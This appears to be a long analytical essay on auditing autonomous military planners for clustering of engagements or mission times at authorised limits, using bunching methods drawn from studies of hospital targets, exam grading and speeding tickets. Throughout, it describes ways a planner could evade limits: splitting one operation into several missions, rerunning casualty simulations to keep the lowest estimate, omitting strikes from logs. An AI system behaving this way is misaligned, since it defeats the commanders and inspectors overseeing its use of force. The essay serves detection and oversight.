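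A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single digit in the file changes the string completely, and nobody can feasibly work out the contents from the string. A state can therefore hand over the hash soon after an engagement and keep the record secret. If a dispute arises, the state shows the record to an inspector, who recalculates the hash and compares it with the one handed over earlier. The state could also include the previous record's hash in each new record, so that if an entry were removed from the middle, the hash stored in the next record would not match the record now before it.

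For a bunching audit, the state could deposit one hash for each day's log without revealing how many strikes took place. An entry can be changed until the state deposits its hash, so with weekly deposits, someone who knows on Friday that Tuesday's count reached thirteen still has time to change the record.

The method proves only that a record has not changed since its deposit. A false entry still gets a valid hash, and an engagement that never entered the log leaves no break in the chain. Both kinds of misreporting could produce a heap at twelve. To detect them, the auditor has to compare the log with records that other people keep for other reasons. Suppose the depot issued 8,900 munitions over the period and took back 150, and the log accounts for 8,600. That leaves 150 unaccounted for, which may be duds, losses or unrecorded strikes. If most of them come from windows that stopped at twelve,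 unrecorded strikes become the more likely explanation.

### Who gets to see the log

A force's own inspector can in principle use every field, including the scoring formula and the orders that set the limits, but is also the inspector most likely to report to the commander whose limits are under review. Secrecy within the force may also keep the inspector from seeing some operations. An inspector cleared for only one unit's log can't add up a target's total if a special forces unit carried out half of the strikes.

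An ally running a joint operation might receive counts, limits and times without the names of targets. It could use these to find a heap but not to detect a split. If the force instead replaced each target's name with a random code and used the same code throughout the log, the ally could add up engagements by target without learning what the targets were. Shifting all the dates by a secret number of days would hide the timing of operations without changing the intervals between them. Rounding the counts to the nearest five would make the test unusable while protecting little information.

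A treaty body would probably see the least. Türkiye said for the record on 4 September that nothing in the expert group's report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. A bunching test needs none of these, only records of what the system did. But without the code, inspectors can't check how the software counts an engagement or run the planner to see what it would do under a different limit. States have also shown little interest in scrutiny of any kind. According to Anews, the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was disappointed that procedural disagreements had kept the November conference from reviewing how states implement the existing convention.

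States could disclose less by running the test themselves. The state and the treaty body would agree on a program for the test, and the state would run it on a log whose hashes it had already deposited, then release only the histogram. Inspectors would then ask to see a few dozen records chosen at random and check them against the hashes. They would learn the number of engagements in each window, which some armies would still refuse to reveal.

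### Missing records

Random gaps only make a log shorter, but gaps are a problem when the chance that a record is missing depends on how close the operation came to the limit.

The log must show whether the system measured each value or filled it in. When a drone doesn't return, its data is often lost. If longer missions are more dangerous, the share of missions missing from the log rises gradually with their length, and a fitted curve can account for that. Filling in the missing values can do more harm. If the software enters the authorised maximum of 240 minutes for every drone that fails to report back, sixty lost drones add sixty missions at exactly 240 minutes, and the auditor finds substantial bunching at the limit that no planner caused. The same happens when a link fails and the log keeps the planned number of engagements instead of the actual number.

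Secrecy can produce a false heap too. Suppose the rule had no effect in the log with a limit of twelve, so that 68 windows contained twelve engagements and 62 contained thirteen. Windows above twelve need an officer's approval, and the army files half of those approvals in a more secret system that the auditor can't see. The auditor's copy then has 68 windows at twelve but only 31 at thirteen, and all the higher bars are also half their true height. A test for a jump in the density would flag the limit. A smooth curve fitted through the bars on both sides would pass below 68 at twelve, and the auditor would count the difference as excess mass.

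Missing records can just as easily hide a heap. In the original version of that log, 130 windows stopped at twelve where 68 were expected. Suppose no officer ever answered the approval requests for 60 of them, and the export program leaves out windows with unfinished paperwork. The auditor then receives 70 windows at twelve, close to the expected 68, and sees nothing unusual.

An auditor who knows how many windows are missing can work out how much they could matter. Suppose 40 are missing from the original log. If all 40 had twelve engagements, the excess at twelve would be 102 windows instead of 62. If all 40 had thirteen, the count at thirteen would rise from 20 to 60, and the gap above the limit would almost disappear. The missing windows could therefore remove the evidence of a gap in this log, but not the evidence of a heap.

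This calculation requires a serial number for every window or mission, issued before launch and stored somewhere other than on the drone. If the planned number of engagements is stored with it, the auditor can also check whether records go missing more often near the limit. If 4% of records were missing for missions planned for eleven or twelve engagements, but 30% for those planned for thirteen, the difference would need to be explained before anyone fitted a curve.

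The other side may hold some of the missing data. Kallenborn argues that investigators should examine lost drones, since Russia and Ukraine lose enough of them for investigators to collect many. A recovered drone may still hold flight logs, altitude data, images and video. He wants to use this evidence to determine whether a weapon operated autonomously, but an auditor could also compare it with the army's log. If 50 recovered drones had each clearly carried out a strike and the log contained only 41 of those strikes, the auditor would have direct evidence of under-recording. The auditor could then check whether the nine missing strikes came from windows that stopped at twelve.

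Recovered drones are a poor sample for a histogram because they include only drones that were lost and then found. Kallenborn adds that sophisticated military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, so the most capable systems could be the hardest to check. The enemy is also usually the one that recovers a drone, and it has its own reasons to alter the data. An auditor could trust the data more if each drone signed its records with a secret key during flight, since an enemy without the key couldn't forge a record of an extra strike.

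## Operational reasons for clustering

Even a complete and accurate log can contain a cluster that the limit did not cause. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), a study of money launderers and bank alert thresholds, points out that most bunching estimates assume the distribution would be smooth without the threshold. Data from military operations often aren't smooth, because munitions come in racks and aircraft fly until their fuel runs low. One of the resulting clusters may happen to lie at the limit.

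| Cause of the heap | What else the records would contain | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Magazine, salvo or fuel | Empty launchers or low tanks; heaps at other multiples of the load | Munitions and fuel left at the end |
| Supply of targets | No eligible target left | A sensor that the planner doesn't control |
| Limit copied from past practice | The same stopping point before the order | The papers behind the order |
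| Another rule with the same value | Stops that fit the other rule's clock better | Missions that only one rule covers |
| Rounding or estimation | Heaps at other round numbers; revised estimates | Every version of the estimate, with its inputs |
| Engineers' safety margin | A heap at a fixed distance below the limit | The planner's settings |
| Real reduction | Eligible targets that no unit engages later | Munitions stocks and later windows |

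The limit does cause the heap in the last two rows, but neither cause defeats its purpose.

### Magazines, salvos and fuel

The best public figures come from air defence, where much of the work is already automated. The American Patriot system can carry out a whole engagement by itself, although the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) reports that the Army no longer uses this mode because of past friendly-fire incidents. A Patriot launcher can hold 16 PAC-3 interceptors, 12 of the larger PAC-3 MSEs, or eight PAC-3s and six MSEs, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 Missile*. A battery of THAAD, which defends a larger area, has six launchers with eight interceptors each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) System* (2026).

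Crews usually fire more than one interceptor at a target. Curtis, a commentator for Warrior Maven, says the standard doctrine is to fire at least two, and often three, at each incoming ballistic missile. If the log records each target as one engagement, crews with these loads would have to stop at the following engagement counts.

| Load | Interceptors | Engagements at two shots each | Engagements at three shots each |
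|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot launcher, PAC-3 MSE | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Patriot launcher, mixed | 14 | 7 | 4, with two interceptors left |
| Patriot launcher, PAC-3 | 16 | 8 | 5, with one interceptor left |
| THAAD battery | 48 | 24 | 16 |

Two launchers with 12 PAC-3 MSE interceptors each can engage twelve targets at two shots per target. If the crew couldn't reload within six hours, the engagement counts in the log would cluster at twelve, with none higher, whether or not a quota of twelve applied. A gap above the limit is therefore not evidence against an equipment cause.

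The auditor needs to know the launcher's actual load, because it can differ from capacity. The War Zone shows a US Marine Corps launcher with ten interceptors in place and room for 20. The auditor also needs to know the firing doctrine at the time. The Heritage Foundation (2026) estimates that a revised doctrine would reduce the number of PAC-3 MSE interceptors needed in an Indo-Pacific conflict by 21.8%, and THAAD interceptors by 43.5%. If crews fired fewer shots at each target, the same launcher would run out after more engagements, and the natural heap would move up.

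Several standard quantities can also combine to produce a single heap. *Hours Worked and the U.S. Distribution of Real Annual Earnings 1976-2019* (2020) found many people reporting exactly 2,080 working hours a year, probably because they thought of 40 hours a week for 52 weeks. Similarly, three drones with four munitions each would produce a heap at twelve engagements, which an analyst who checked only the capacity of a single drone would not expect.

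How long a drone's fuel lasts depends on wind and payload. Suppose a drone has fuel for about 240 minutes and may operate autonomously for at most 240. If fuel ends the missions, their lengths vary, perhaps from 215 to 255 minutes, but the drones land with nearly the same reserve. If the time limit ends them, their lengths cluster tightly below 240 minutes and the amount of fuel left varies. The auditor can plot mission length and remaining fuel to see which clusters more tightly.

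### Targets and the opponent's tempo

A defender can't engage more targets than the enemy sends. CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)* reports that about 4,500 rockets and mortar shells were launched into Israel in the summer of 2014. Iron Dome, which ignores rockets that will fall on open ground, selected around 800 for interception. The pace of attacks can also change quickly. Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* notes that after fighting resumed, Iran at first launched less often than before the ceasefire.

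An irregular supply of targets tends to spread the counts out. It produces a heap only if targets come in batches, for example if the enemy often sends drones in groups of twelve and the planner engages all of them. A separate radar would then show twelve drones in most of the windows with twelve engagements. If the enemy knew about the approval rule, it might send fourteen at a time so that the last two arrived while the planner waited for an officer. The radar would then show two drones beyond the twelve engaged, and the limit would still have caused the heap, because the enemy chose the group size to exploit it.

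A defender may leave targets unengaged to save ammunition rather than because of the quota. Park estimates that the United States has fewer than 1,000 Patriot interceptors and about 250 THAAD interceptors, and warns that commanders may have to take more risks with what they let through. War on the Rocks lists exhausted magazines first among the ways in which current air defences fail under sustained mass attack. A planner responding to the quota will leave targets alone mainly after twelve engagements, while one saving interceptors will also do so after nine, ten or eleven, and more often as stocks fall.

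### Limits that follow practice, and rules that coincide

An officer setting a limit may base it on what units already do. If drone teams normally set out with twelve munitions, a quota of twelve is convenient because it won't require them to change what they do. In that case, the clustering at twelve existed before the limit.

A limit taken from past records can still have an effect. Suppose staff officers set it at the value that 95% of past windows did not exceed. If that distribution was smooth and activity stays the same, a hard cap would stop about 50 of the next 1,000 windows, and the resulting heap would be entirely due to the cap. The auditor therefore has to check whether the old records already had a heap at that value. Staff papers may show why the officers chose it. A number chosen for diplomatic reasons or copied from another army is less likely to coincide with a natural stopping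 point.

Two rules can also set the same limit. Suppose autonomous operation may last 240 minutes from the moment a human authorises the mission, and air traffic controllers reserve a corridor for 240 minutes from take-off. If authorisation comes between 10 and 40 minutes after take-off, missions that end because the corridor closes will last close to 240 minutes measured from take-off, but between 200 and 230 minutes measured from authorisation. The auditor can therefore distinguish the two rules by drawing the histogram from both starting points. If both clocks start at take-off, the auditor needs missions that only one of the rules covers, such as flights outside controlled airspace. Without such missions, the auditor can attribute the cluster only to the two rules together.

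### Numbers that people round or estimate

*Exposure Effects on Count Outcomes with Observational Data* (2022) gives an example of how an exact count and a guess can become the same record. A smoker who remembers smoking exactly 20 cigarettes and another who estimates that she smoked about a pack both report 20.

Analysts usually correct for rounding by measuring the heaps at other round numbers, but people may round some values more often than others. *Sex, lies and self-reported counts* (2014) explains that analysts can't ignore rounding when its probability depends on the true value. For example, officers may record a predicted toll of 8 as 8 but a predicted toll of 28 as 30. The log would then have almost no heap at 10 and a large one at 30, even if no rule applied at 30.

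Predicted casualties are harder to audit than engagements because they depend on the analyst's judgement. Under the 2003 rule in Iraq, which required approval above 30 predicted civilian deaths, an analyst who expected between 25 and 35 could honestly write 30. Another who expected 33 could also write 30 to avoid the delay of seeking approval, and there was not yet a count of deaths to check either estimate against.

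Software can produce the same effect by repeating a calculation. Suppose a simulation's predictions vary randomly around 33 with a standard deviation of four. A single run has about a 23% chance of giving 30 or less. If the planner runs it three times and keeps the lowest result, the chance is about 54%. The log should therefore keep every run, with its weapon, time and aim point. The limit may have protected people if the prediction fell from 36 to 29 because the planner moved the strike from noon to three in the morning, but not if the plan stayed the same and only the estimate fell.

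The auditor can also compare predictions with results. If strikes predicted to kill 26 to 30 people kill as many on average as strikes predicted to kill 31 to 35, the lower predictions are probably too low. This comparison requires many strikes and reliable death counts, and an army may lack both.

### Margins that engineers build in

A planner may leave a margin below a limit to allow for delays, as in the earlier example of missions planned for 224 minutes. Engineers can also write a fixed margin into the software. If every drone turns back at 225 minutes, missions bunch at 225 minutes in both calm weather and storms, whereas a margin calculated by the planner would grow with uncertainty about delays.

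The settings file should contain the number 225, and the design documents should give the reason for it. If engineers subtracted 15 minutes from the limit, the limit caused the heap, through a precaution most commanders would welcome. If they chose 225 because the engine overheats after that long, the heap would exist even without the limit.

Even with a documented margin, the planner may be splitting one operation into several missions to stay under the limit. If drones often turn back at 225 minutes and another drone takes over the same target at 226, the operation has continued past the limit under a second mission number.

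### When the limit works

A heap can also mean that people are doing what the rule requires. The clearest evidence comes from English hospitals, where a target introduced in 2004 required emergency departments to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients (95% from 2010) within four hours of arrival. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the weekly target paid about 300 dollars for each patient over four hours, more than twice what it earned from an average emergency patient.

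*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) studied 24.7 million visits to 184 English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The histogram of waiting times, which include time spent in treatment, has a very large spike just before the 240-minute target. Data from a major American hospital have no such spike.

The researchers had no systematic records from before the target and no English hospitals without it, so they estimated the counterfactual from the histogram. They grouped waits into ten-minute bins and fitted a tenth-degree polynomial, leaving out the range from 180 to 400 minutes. They chose the lower edge of that range by eye and moved the upper edge until the missing mass equalled the excess. By this estimate, the target shortened the average wait in the affected range by 21 minutes, or 8%. For patients moved from above four hours to below, the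 average wait fell by 59 minutes.

Patients with long waits tend to be sicker, so shortening their waits to under four hours raises the admission rate in that group even if doctors treat everyone as before. To measure the effect on treatment, Gruber and colleagues calculated how much this reshuffling would change each outcome and attributed the remaining difference to the target. They assumed that the patients who moved were like those who still waited longer than four hours. The two groups were similar in age and in how often they arrived by ambulance, but the patients who moved had slightly worse medical histories. If anything, that would make the estimated fall in deaths too small.

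| Outcome | Estimated effect of the target |
|---|---|
| Admission to a ward | Up 4.6 percentage points, or 12% |
| Tests in the emergency department | Up 5% |
| Procedures after admission | No significant change |
| Total cost over 30 days | Up about 5% |
| Deaths within 30 days | Down 0.4 percentage points, or 14% |
| Deaths within a year | Down 3% |

The same heap therefore reflected both a benefit and some gaming. Many of the additional admissions seem to have been placeholders, in which moving the patient to a ward ended the recorded wait but led to little further treatment. This resembles splitting, because the hospital met the target by moving part of the stay into another record. But the shorter waits seem to have saved lives. Deaths fell most among patients with severe conditions, whose waits had also fallen most. When wards were crowded, hospitals admitted fewer additional patients,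 but deaths fell by about the same amount, so the additional admissions probably didn't cause the fall.

Misreporting explains little of the spike. If staff had entered false times, some final digits should have appeared more often than others, and a check for this pattern suggested that fewer than 1% of records were wrong. Many hospitals also narrowly missed the target and paid fines they could have avoided by changing a few more entries.

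The estimated fall in deaths is less certain than the spike because it depends on curves drawn across a gap of more than three hours and on the assumption about which patients moved. The version published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) still gives 21 minutes and 14%. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, an editorial by Black (2022), supports the direction of the effect with a separate study of complete English records, which linked waits much longer than four hours to more deaths among admitted patients.

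Other researchers emphasise the target's harms. *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care* reports complaints that the target encouraged cheating, produced unreliable data and left junior doctors less time for training. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, who studied a six-hour target in New Zealand, describe gaming under the English target as well documented and ask why it varies between organisations and over time. An average across all English hospitals could hide this variation, and a single histogram for a whole army could hide similar variation.

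A real reduction in activity can also be harmful. In *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching*, Lu, Wang and Xie study a Chinese health insurance scheme that stops paying once a patient's yearly spending reaches a cap. Spending clustered at the cap, which they attribute to reduced care rather than false reports because providers filed the claims. Patients who would have spent well beyond the cap made about seven visits a year instead of sixteen, mostly by giving up routine care. Similarly, an air defence battery with a quota of twelve interceptions could comply by letting a thirteenth missile hit a town.

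If a reduction is real, a military log should show eligible targets that no unit engages later and munitions that return to the depot. To judge whether the reduction did any good, an auditor would also need records of what the rule was meant to protect, such as independent reports of civilian harm. The hospital researchers could link waiting times to official death records for this purpose.

### Checks within a single log

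Three checks can separate many of these causes without data from another unit or period. In the log with a quota of twelve, 130 windows stopped at exactly twelve engagements, compared with the 68 predicted by the trend. If the 62 extra windows all came from higher counts, 420 windows reached at least twelve engagements, and about 31% of them stopped at twelve, compared with an expected 16%.

If each launcher can engage six targets before it is empty, windows should also tend to stop at six, where the quota has no direct effect. The auditor can calculate what share of the windows that reached six stopped there and compare it with the shares at five and seven. If the share at six is also about twice as high as expected, the launcher's load could explain the whole heap at twelve. If it is no higher than at five and seven, an empty launcher is a less likely explanation.

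This check fails if the unit always deploys its launchers in pairs, because it runs out at twelve and never at six. Higher multiples help little because few windows exceed the quota and reach 18 or 24. An auditor who uses the heap at six to estimate the background mass at twelve must also justify the comparison. Huang advises explaining why the background would be the same at both values and including the estimate's sampling error.

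**Targets and munitions left over.** The next table shows two logs with identical histograms, although the planner stopped at twelve engagements for a different reason in each.

| Situation when the window ended at twelve | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| No munitions left | 45 | 108 |
| Munitions left, but no eligible target | 25 | 17 |
| Both left | 60 | 5 |
| Total | 130 | 130 |

In log B, the planner could have continued in only five windows, so the quota can have stopped it in at most five. In log A, it could have continued in 60, close to the excess of 62 estimated from the trend. A planner that was saving ammunition might also stop with targets and munitions left, so the auditor should check the windows that ended at eleven. If both were left in only 5 of those 74 windows, or 7%, saving ammunition would not explain the 46% at twelve, and the quota would be the obvious explanation.

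This check can fail because the limit may have determined the load. Depot staff who know about the quota have little reason to issue more than twelve munitions. The clustering in Log B would then seem to have an operational cause, although every team ran out at twelve because of the rule. The number of targets found may also depend on the limit, if the planner stops searching once its quota is full. Conditioning on a quantity that the limit has changed removes part of the effect the auditor is trying to measure. Depot orders that mention the quota would reveal the problem, as would drones loaded with twelve munitions despite having room for sixteen.

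**Timing of the last actions.** When something cuts a window short, its last engagement tends to come earlier. Suppose engagements are spread at random over the 360 minutes. If only twelve targets appear, the twelfth engagement comes after about 332 minutes on average. If engagements stop at twelve when there would otherwise have been fifteen, the twelfth comes after about 270 minutes on average. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern among the Chinese patients, who stopped seeking care up to a month earlier in the year once the cap applied.

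An early end to engagements is stronger evidence against a shortage of targets than it is for the quota, because an empty magazine also ends a window early. The time at which engagements resume helps separate these two explanations, since a quota resets when the new window opens, while a magazine stays empty until a crew reloads it. The quota is the better explanation if engagements resume within minutes of 06:00 after full windows, regardless of when the last reload took place. If they resume after each reload instead, the magazine is the better explanation.

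Both patterns disappear if crews reload at the start of each window. The early end also disappears if the planner predicts that it will use up its quota and spaces its engagements over the full six hours. If the enemy attacks mostly at dawn, that alone will make activity jump at 06:00. The earlier comparison with windows that ended below twelve would reveal this.

### When need and limit coincide

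Suppose the rule is a hard cap and the planner engages every target it can. Write T for the number of eligible targets, M for the number that its munitions can engage and C for the cap. The log then records

R = min(T, M, C).

If every team carries exactly twelve munitions and the cap is also twelve, this becomes R = min(T, 12). Removing either the cap or the load from the formula gives the same result. Each window would have the same count, with the same targets and munitions left over. If crews also reload when the quota resets, the timing is identical too, and no statistical test of the log can distinguish the effect of the cap from the effect of the load.

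In this case, the heap can't be attributed to the cap or the munitions load alone. Teams would still stop at twelve if the army raised only the cap, because they would run out of munitions, or if it issued only more munitions, because of the cap. The auditor can report that the cap has not reduced engagements so far, provided the load didn't depend on the cap. The cap could start to reduce them once the army buys a drone that carries sixteen munitions.

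A few exceptions may be enough to show whether the cap or an operational limit causes the clustering. Suppose that in 30 of the 1,000 windows, a team carried sixteen munitions and had at least sixteen eligible targets. If the count stopped at exactly twelve in 28 of those windows, the cap was almost certainly the reason, even though so few windows barely alter the histogram. If the count reached sixteen in all 30, the auditor would have found 30 breaches. These windows may not be typical, however, since a commander might issue a larger load only before an unusually heavy attack.

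## Comparisons that isolate the effect of the limit

If every team carries exactly as many munitions as the cap allows, the auditor needs records of teams that carry the same load under a different limit. In the usual calculation, called difference-in-bunching, the auditor measures the bunching where the limit applies and subtracts the bunching at the same value where it doesn't.

### Subtracting the background heap

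The invented log with an approval limit of 20 had 124 more windows than expected at 18 to 20 engagements. Suppose its units use a launcher that holds 20 rounds and fire one round at each target. Many windows would then end near 20 even without an approval limit, because crews would have to reload to go higher. Another group of units, which has also logged 2,000 windows, uses the same launcher but needs approval only above 30 engagements.

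| | Limit of 20 | Limit of 30 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows at 18 to 20 engagements | 364 | 330 | 34 |
| Predicted by the fitted line | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| Excess | 124 | 90 | 34 |
| Windows at 21 to 24 engagements | 140 | 174 | −34 |
| Missing mass | 124 | 90 | 34 |

When fitting the line for the units with the limit of 30, the auditor also leaves out the bars around 30, because that limit may have produced a heap there. If the launcher has the same effect in both groups, it accounts for 90 of the 124 extra windows, and the limit accounts for the other 34.

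Subtracting the comparison group's excess removes any error in the counterfactual that both groups share. The curve with a bump at 20 fitted the original log as well as the straight line did, but it lowered the excess there from 124 to 64. It would also lower the comparison group's excess from 90 to 30, so the difference would still be 34. The auditor therefore needs to know only that the hidden shape of the distribution is the same in both groups.

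The difference of 34 windows could still be due to chance. The counts of 364 and 330 have a combined standard error of √(364 + 330), or about 26, so the 95% range for the difference runs from about −18 to 86 and includes zero. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size with a two-sided test at the 5% level would require about 9,400 windows per group, enough to make the effect about 2.8 standard errors. One unit would need more than six years to log that many, but 26 units could do it in about three months.

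These errors do not include uncertainty in the fitted lines. If each line adds an error of about 10 windows, as in the earlier calculation, the error of the difference rises to about 30 windows, and the number of windows required rises to about 12,000. Correlation between neighbouring windows could triple that number.

Averaging the heap below the limit with the gap above it can make the estimate more precise. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, a study of New York school exams, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues average the two because each contains its own chance error. Here the average is again 34, but its standard error is about 16, so the effect is just over two standard errors from zero. With the correlation considered earlier, the standard error would rise to about 27 and the effect would again be indistinguishable from chance. An auditor should therefore choose between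 the heap alone and the average before seeing the data.

The figure of 34 windows also depends on the launcher. It is the number of windows that would have gone past 20 engagements if the army had raised the limit to 30 and kept the same equipment. The launcher alone stops 90 of the 264 windows expected at 21 to 24 engagements, or 34%, so the limit can affect only the other 174. If the limit stops the same share of windows when the launcher is not an obstacle, it would stop about 52 in units with larger launchers.

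### Units with different limits

The comparison in the table relies on units that happen to have different limits. It assumes that without the limit of 20, both groups would have had the same heap at 20 in proportion to their activity. This is the weakest available design, because armies usually have a reason for the limits they set. An army might set 20 for units near towns and 30 for units in open country, where targets are different and crews can reload more easily. The 34 windows could then reflect the terrain rather than the limit.

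An auditor can look for such differences at values where neither limit applies. If the launcher holds its rounds in two racks of ten, both groups should have similar heaps at 10. A large difference there would suggest the groups differ in more than their limits. Similar heaps at 10 are reassuring but don't prove the heaps at 20 would have been the same.

Goff found that two thirds of the published bunching papers he surveyed show a distribution from another group or period as a comparison. He proposes a more formal way to check such a comparison. The auditor matches each percentile of one log with the same percentile of the other and plots the pairs. If the pairs below 18 engagements lie close to a straight line, one distribution is roughly a shifted or stretched copy of the other in that range. The auditor must then assume that the line continues through the range the limit has affected.

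Where the limit is a kink, the auditor should match the groups only on windows below it, because a kink also lowers the counts above it. Lu, Wang and Xie (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting*, point out that these counts usually shrink by a constant percentage. For example, if 22 is the highest count that the kink lowers to 20, a window that would have had 33 engagements has 30. Counts above the limit are therefore a poor guide to how busy the unit would have been without the kink.

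The comparison can also fail when units affect one another. If a unit that has reached its limit of 20 engagements passes its remaining targets to a neighbour with a limit of 30, the neighbour ends fewer windows with 18 to 20 engagements and more with higher counts. This reduces the background heap, so the auditor attributes too much of the bunching to the limit. The auditor should be able to find the transfers in each target's log, provided that both units use the same target numbers.

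The opposite error arises if the army bought 20-round launchers for every unit because most units had a limit of 20. Subtracting the comparison group's heap would then remove part of the limit's effect.

### Dates on which the limit moved

Comparing the same unit before and after its limit changes keeps differences between units from affecting the result. If the limit rises from 20 to 30, a heap caused by the launcher should stay at 20, while one caused by the limit should disappear from 20 and perhaps form again at 30. The auditor has to assume that nothing else affecting the heap changed at about the same time.

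That assumption often fails, because armies move limits when circumstances change. A commander may raise the limit just before an offensive, when there are more targets and crews reload more often. Engineers may install the new limit together with a software update. If officers know the date in advance, they may hold back strikes until the limit rises, which enlarges the old heap just before the change and makes the limit's effect look too large. If officers keep stopping at 20 out of habit for some weeks after the limit rises, the old heap shrinks slowly and an early comparison makes the effect look too small.

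Several changes in the limit give stronger evidence than one. If the heap at 20 disappears when the limit rises and returns when the limit falls back to 20, and this happens in several sectors on different dates, coincidence is unlikely. Units whose limit stayed the same can show how much the heap changed for other reasons. If their heap at 20 fell by 15 windows while the heap in comparable units with a new limit fell by 49, the estimated effect of the new limit is a reduction of 34 windows.

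Such changes can reveal a lot, as New York's Regents exams show. Students in the state's high schools must pass these exams to graduate. The pass mark was 55 or 65 out of 100, depending on the diploma and the year the student started. Until 2012, teachers at the student's own school graded the exams. Here the heap is at and just above the pass mark, because a higher score is better for the student.

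Dee and colleagues studied about 1.6 million exams in core subjects that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a sixth-degree polynomial to the scores, as in the Danish tax study. They could set the excluded range in advance because the rules required a second grading of mathematics and science exams that scored 60 to 64. The missing mass below the pass marks was about as large as the excess at and above them. This balance was a real check because they hadn't used it to set the range. They estimated that teachers raised about 6% of all scores to reach a pass mark, and 44% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short.

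As the state phased out the 55-point requirement, the heap of scores at 55 shrank and the one at 65 grew, most visibly from 2008. Tests for younger pupils in the city also had important cutoffs, but the state graded them centrally, and there is no heap in their scores.

The grading rules then changed in stages. The Wall Street Journal reported on the heaps in February 2011, and in May the state ordered schools to stop re-scoring exams that fell just short. About half of the city's high schools piloted central grading for the June 2012 exams, and all of them used it by June 2013. The table gives the estimated share of scores just below 65 that teachers raised.

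| June exams | Grading | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | At the student's school, with re-scoring | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | At the student's school, without re-scoring | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | Central in pilot schools only | 0.4% (not significant) | 12.3% |
| 2013 | Central in all schools | None | None |

The pilot gives the clearest comparison. Between 2011 and 2012, the share fell by 16.8 percentage points in pilot schools and 0.7 points in the others, which suggests that central grading removed about 16 points. The schools weren't chosen by lottery, but Dee and colleagues found no sign of systematic selection. The much larger fall in 2011 is harder to attribute to the ban on re-scoring alone, because teachers had also just seen newspaper reports of the heaps in their scores. The data also don't show whether central grading would have been enough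 without the ban, because no school graded centrally while re-scoring was still allowed.

These reforms changed who could alter the score but left the 65-point mark in place, so the disappearance of the heap points to misreporting rather than extra studying. An army could make the same comparison by leaving the limit at 20 and having another office count the engagements from sensor data. If the heap disappears from the new counts, the unit's own records were probably wrong. If it remains, the planner did stop at 20 or split its operations, and the auditor can check totals by target to find out which.

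### Limits varied at random

Randomly chosen limits provide the strongest evidence, because terrain, targets and equipment should then be similar on average under each limit. Suppose officers consider any limit from 20 to 30 safe for a sector, and a random draw at the start of each week sets the unit's limit at either 20 or 30. The auditor compares the heap at 20 in weeks when the limit is 20 with the heap at 20 in weeks when it is 30. The weeks with a limit of 20 can also provide the background at 30.

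Weeks under each limit can serve as the background for the other only if the limits are far enough apart. In the invented log, the gap above 20 ends at 24 engagements, well before any heap near 30 would begin. If the limits were 20 and 24, the gap from the lower limit would distort the background at the higher one. Under hard caps, weeks capped at 20 contain no higher counts, so they can't be used to estimate the background at 30.

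The design depends on people following the draw. If a commander keeps the limit at 20 in dangerous weeks when the draw was 30, the remaining weeks at 30 are unusually safe. The auditor should then compare all weeks by the limit the draw assigned, including those when the commander overruled it. This preserves the random comparison but dilutes the estimated effect.

Unfinished work can also make one week's results depend on the previous week's limit. A planner that reaches its limit on Sunday may postpone strikes until Monday, when the new draw may set a higher one. Leaving out the first day or two of each week reduces this problem. Longer periods between draws also help, but they leave fewer independent comparisons. The 2,000 windows of the original log cover only about 71 weeks of one unit's operations.

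Randomisation removes systematic differences between the groups but doesn't reduce chance error, so the earlier requirement of about 9,400 windows per limit still applies if the effect is as small as 34 in 2,000. The results also apply only to the range of limits that officers are willing to try. For example, an experiment with limits of 20 and 30 can't show how many strikes the planner would carry out with no limit. Even within that range, a commander has to accept that the random draw may allow more force in some weeks, or leave an air defence unit with less room to respond in others.

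An army could instead keep the limit fixed and randomly vary how much the planner loses by crossing it. Officers might answer approval requests within ten minutes in some weeks and thirty in others. A larger heap in the slower weeks would be evidence that the planner avoids the delay. New York ran a similar experiment in its schools. From 2007 to 2010, the city randomly selected schools for a bonus scheme that paid up to $3,000 per staff member if the school met targets that included exam results. Dee and colleagues estimate that teachers raised 41% of scores just below the pass mark in schools with the bonus and 44% in schools without it. The bonus therefore doesn't seem to have caused the exam heaps, and the researchers think teachers mainly wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing.

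### Tracing the heap to one planner, unit or version

A histogram for a whole fleet can hide large differences between units. Suppose ten units each contributed 200 windows to the original log. The heap could come from all ten equally or from only five, as the next table shows.

| Average windows per unit | All ten units respond | Five that respond | Five that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 18 to 20 engagements | 36 | 49 | 24 |
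| At 21 to 24 engagements | 14 | 2 | 26 |

The fleet-wide histogram is the same whether all ten units respond to the limit or only five do, with 364 windows in the heap and 140 in the gap. If all ten respond, each unit stops at 20 in about half of the windows that would have gone past it. If only five respond, those five almost never go past 20, and the other five behave as if there were no limit. An economist looking at the combined histogram could mistake the five unresponsive units for friction. A separate histogram for each unit shows the difference, most clearly in the gap. When only five respond, those units have two windows each in the gap and the others have 26 each.

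Goncalves and Mello (2018), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, used differences of this kind to find out who was responsible for a heap in Florida speeding tickets. They analysed 1.1 million tickets from 1,591 highway patrol officers and found a very large heap at exactly 9 miles per hour over the limit. The fine for driving 10 over is about $75 higher. Officers usually know how fast a driver was going, but they can write a lower speed on the ticket.

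The heap of tickets at 9 over depended on which officer wrote the ticket rather than where. A third of the officers wrote less than 2% of their tickets for 9 over. If drivers had caused the heap by keeping just below the speed that brought a higher fine, these officers should have recorded it too. The officers who wrote many tickets for 9 over in one year also tended to do so in other years and in other counties.

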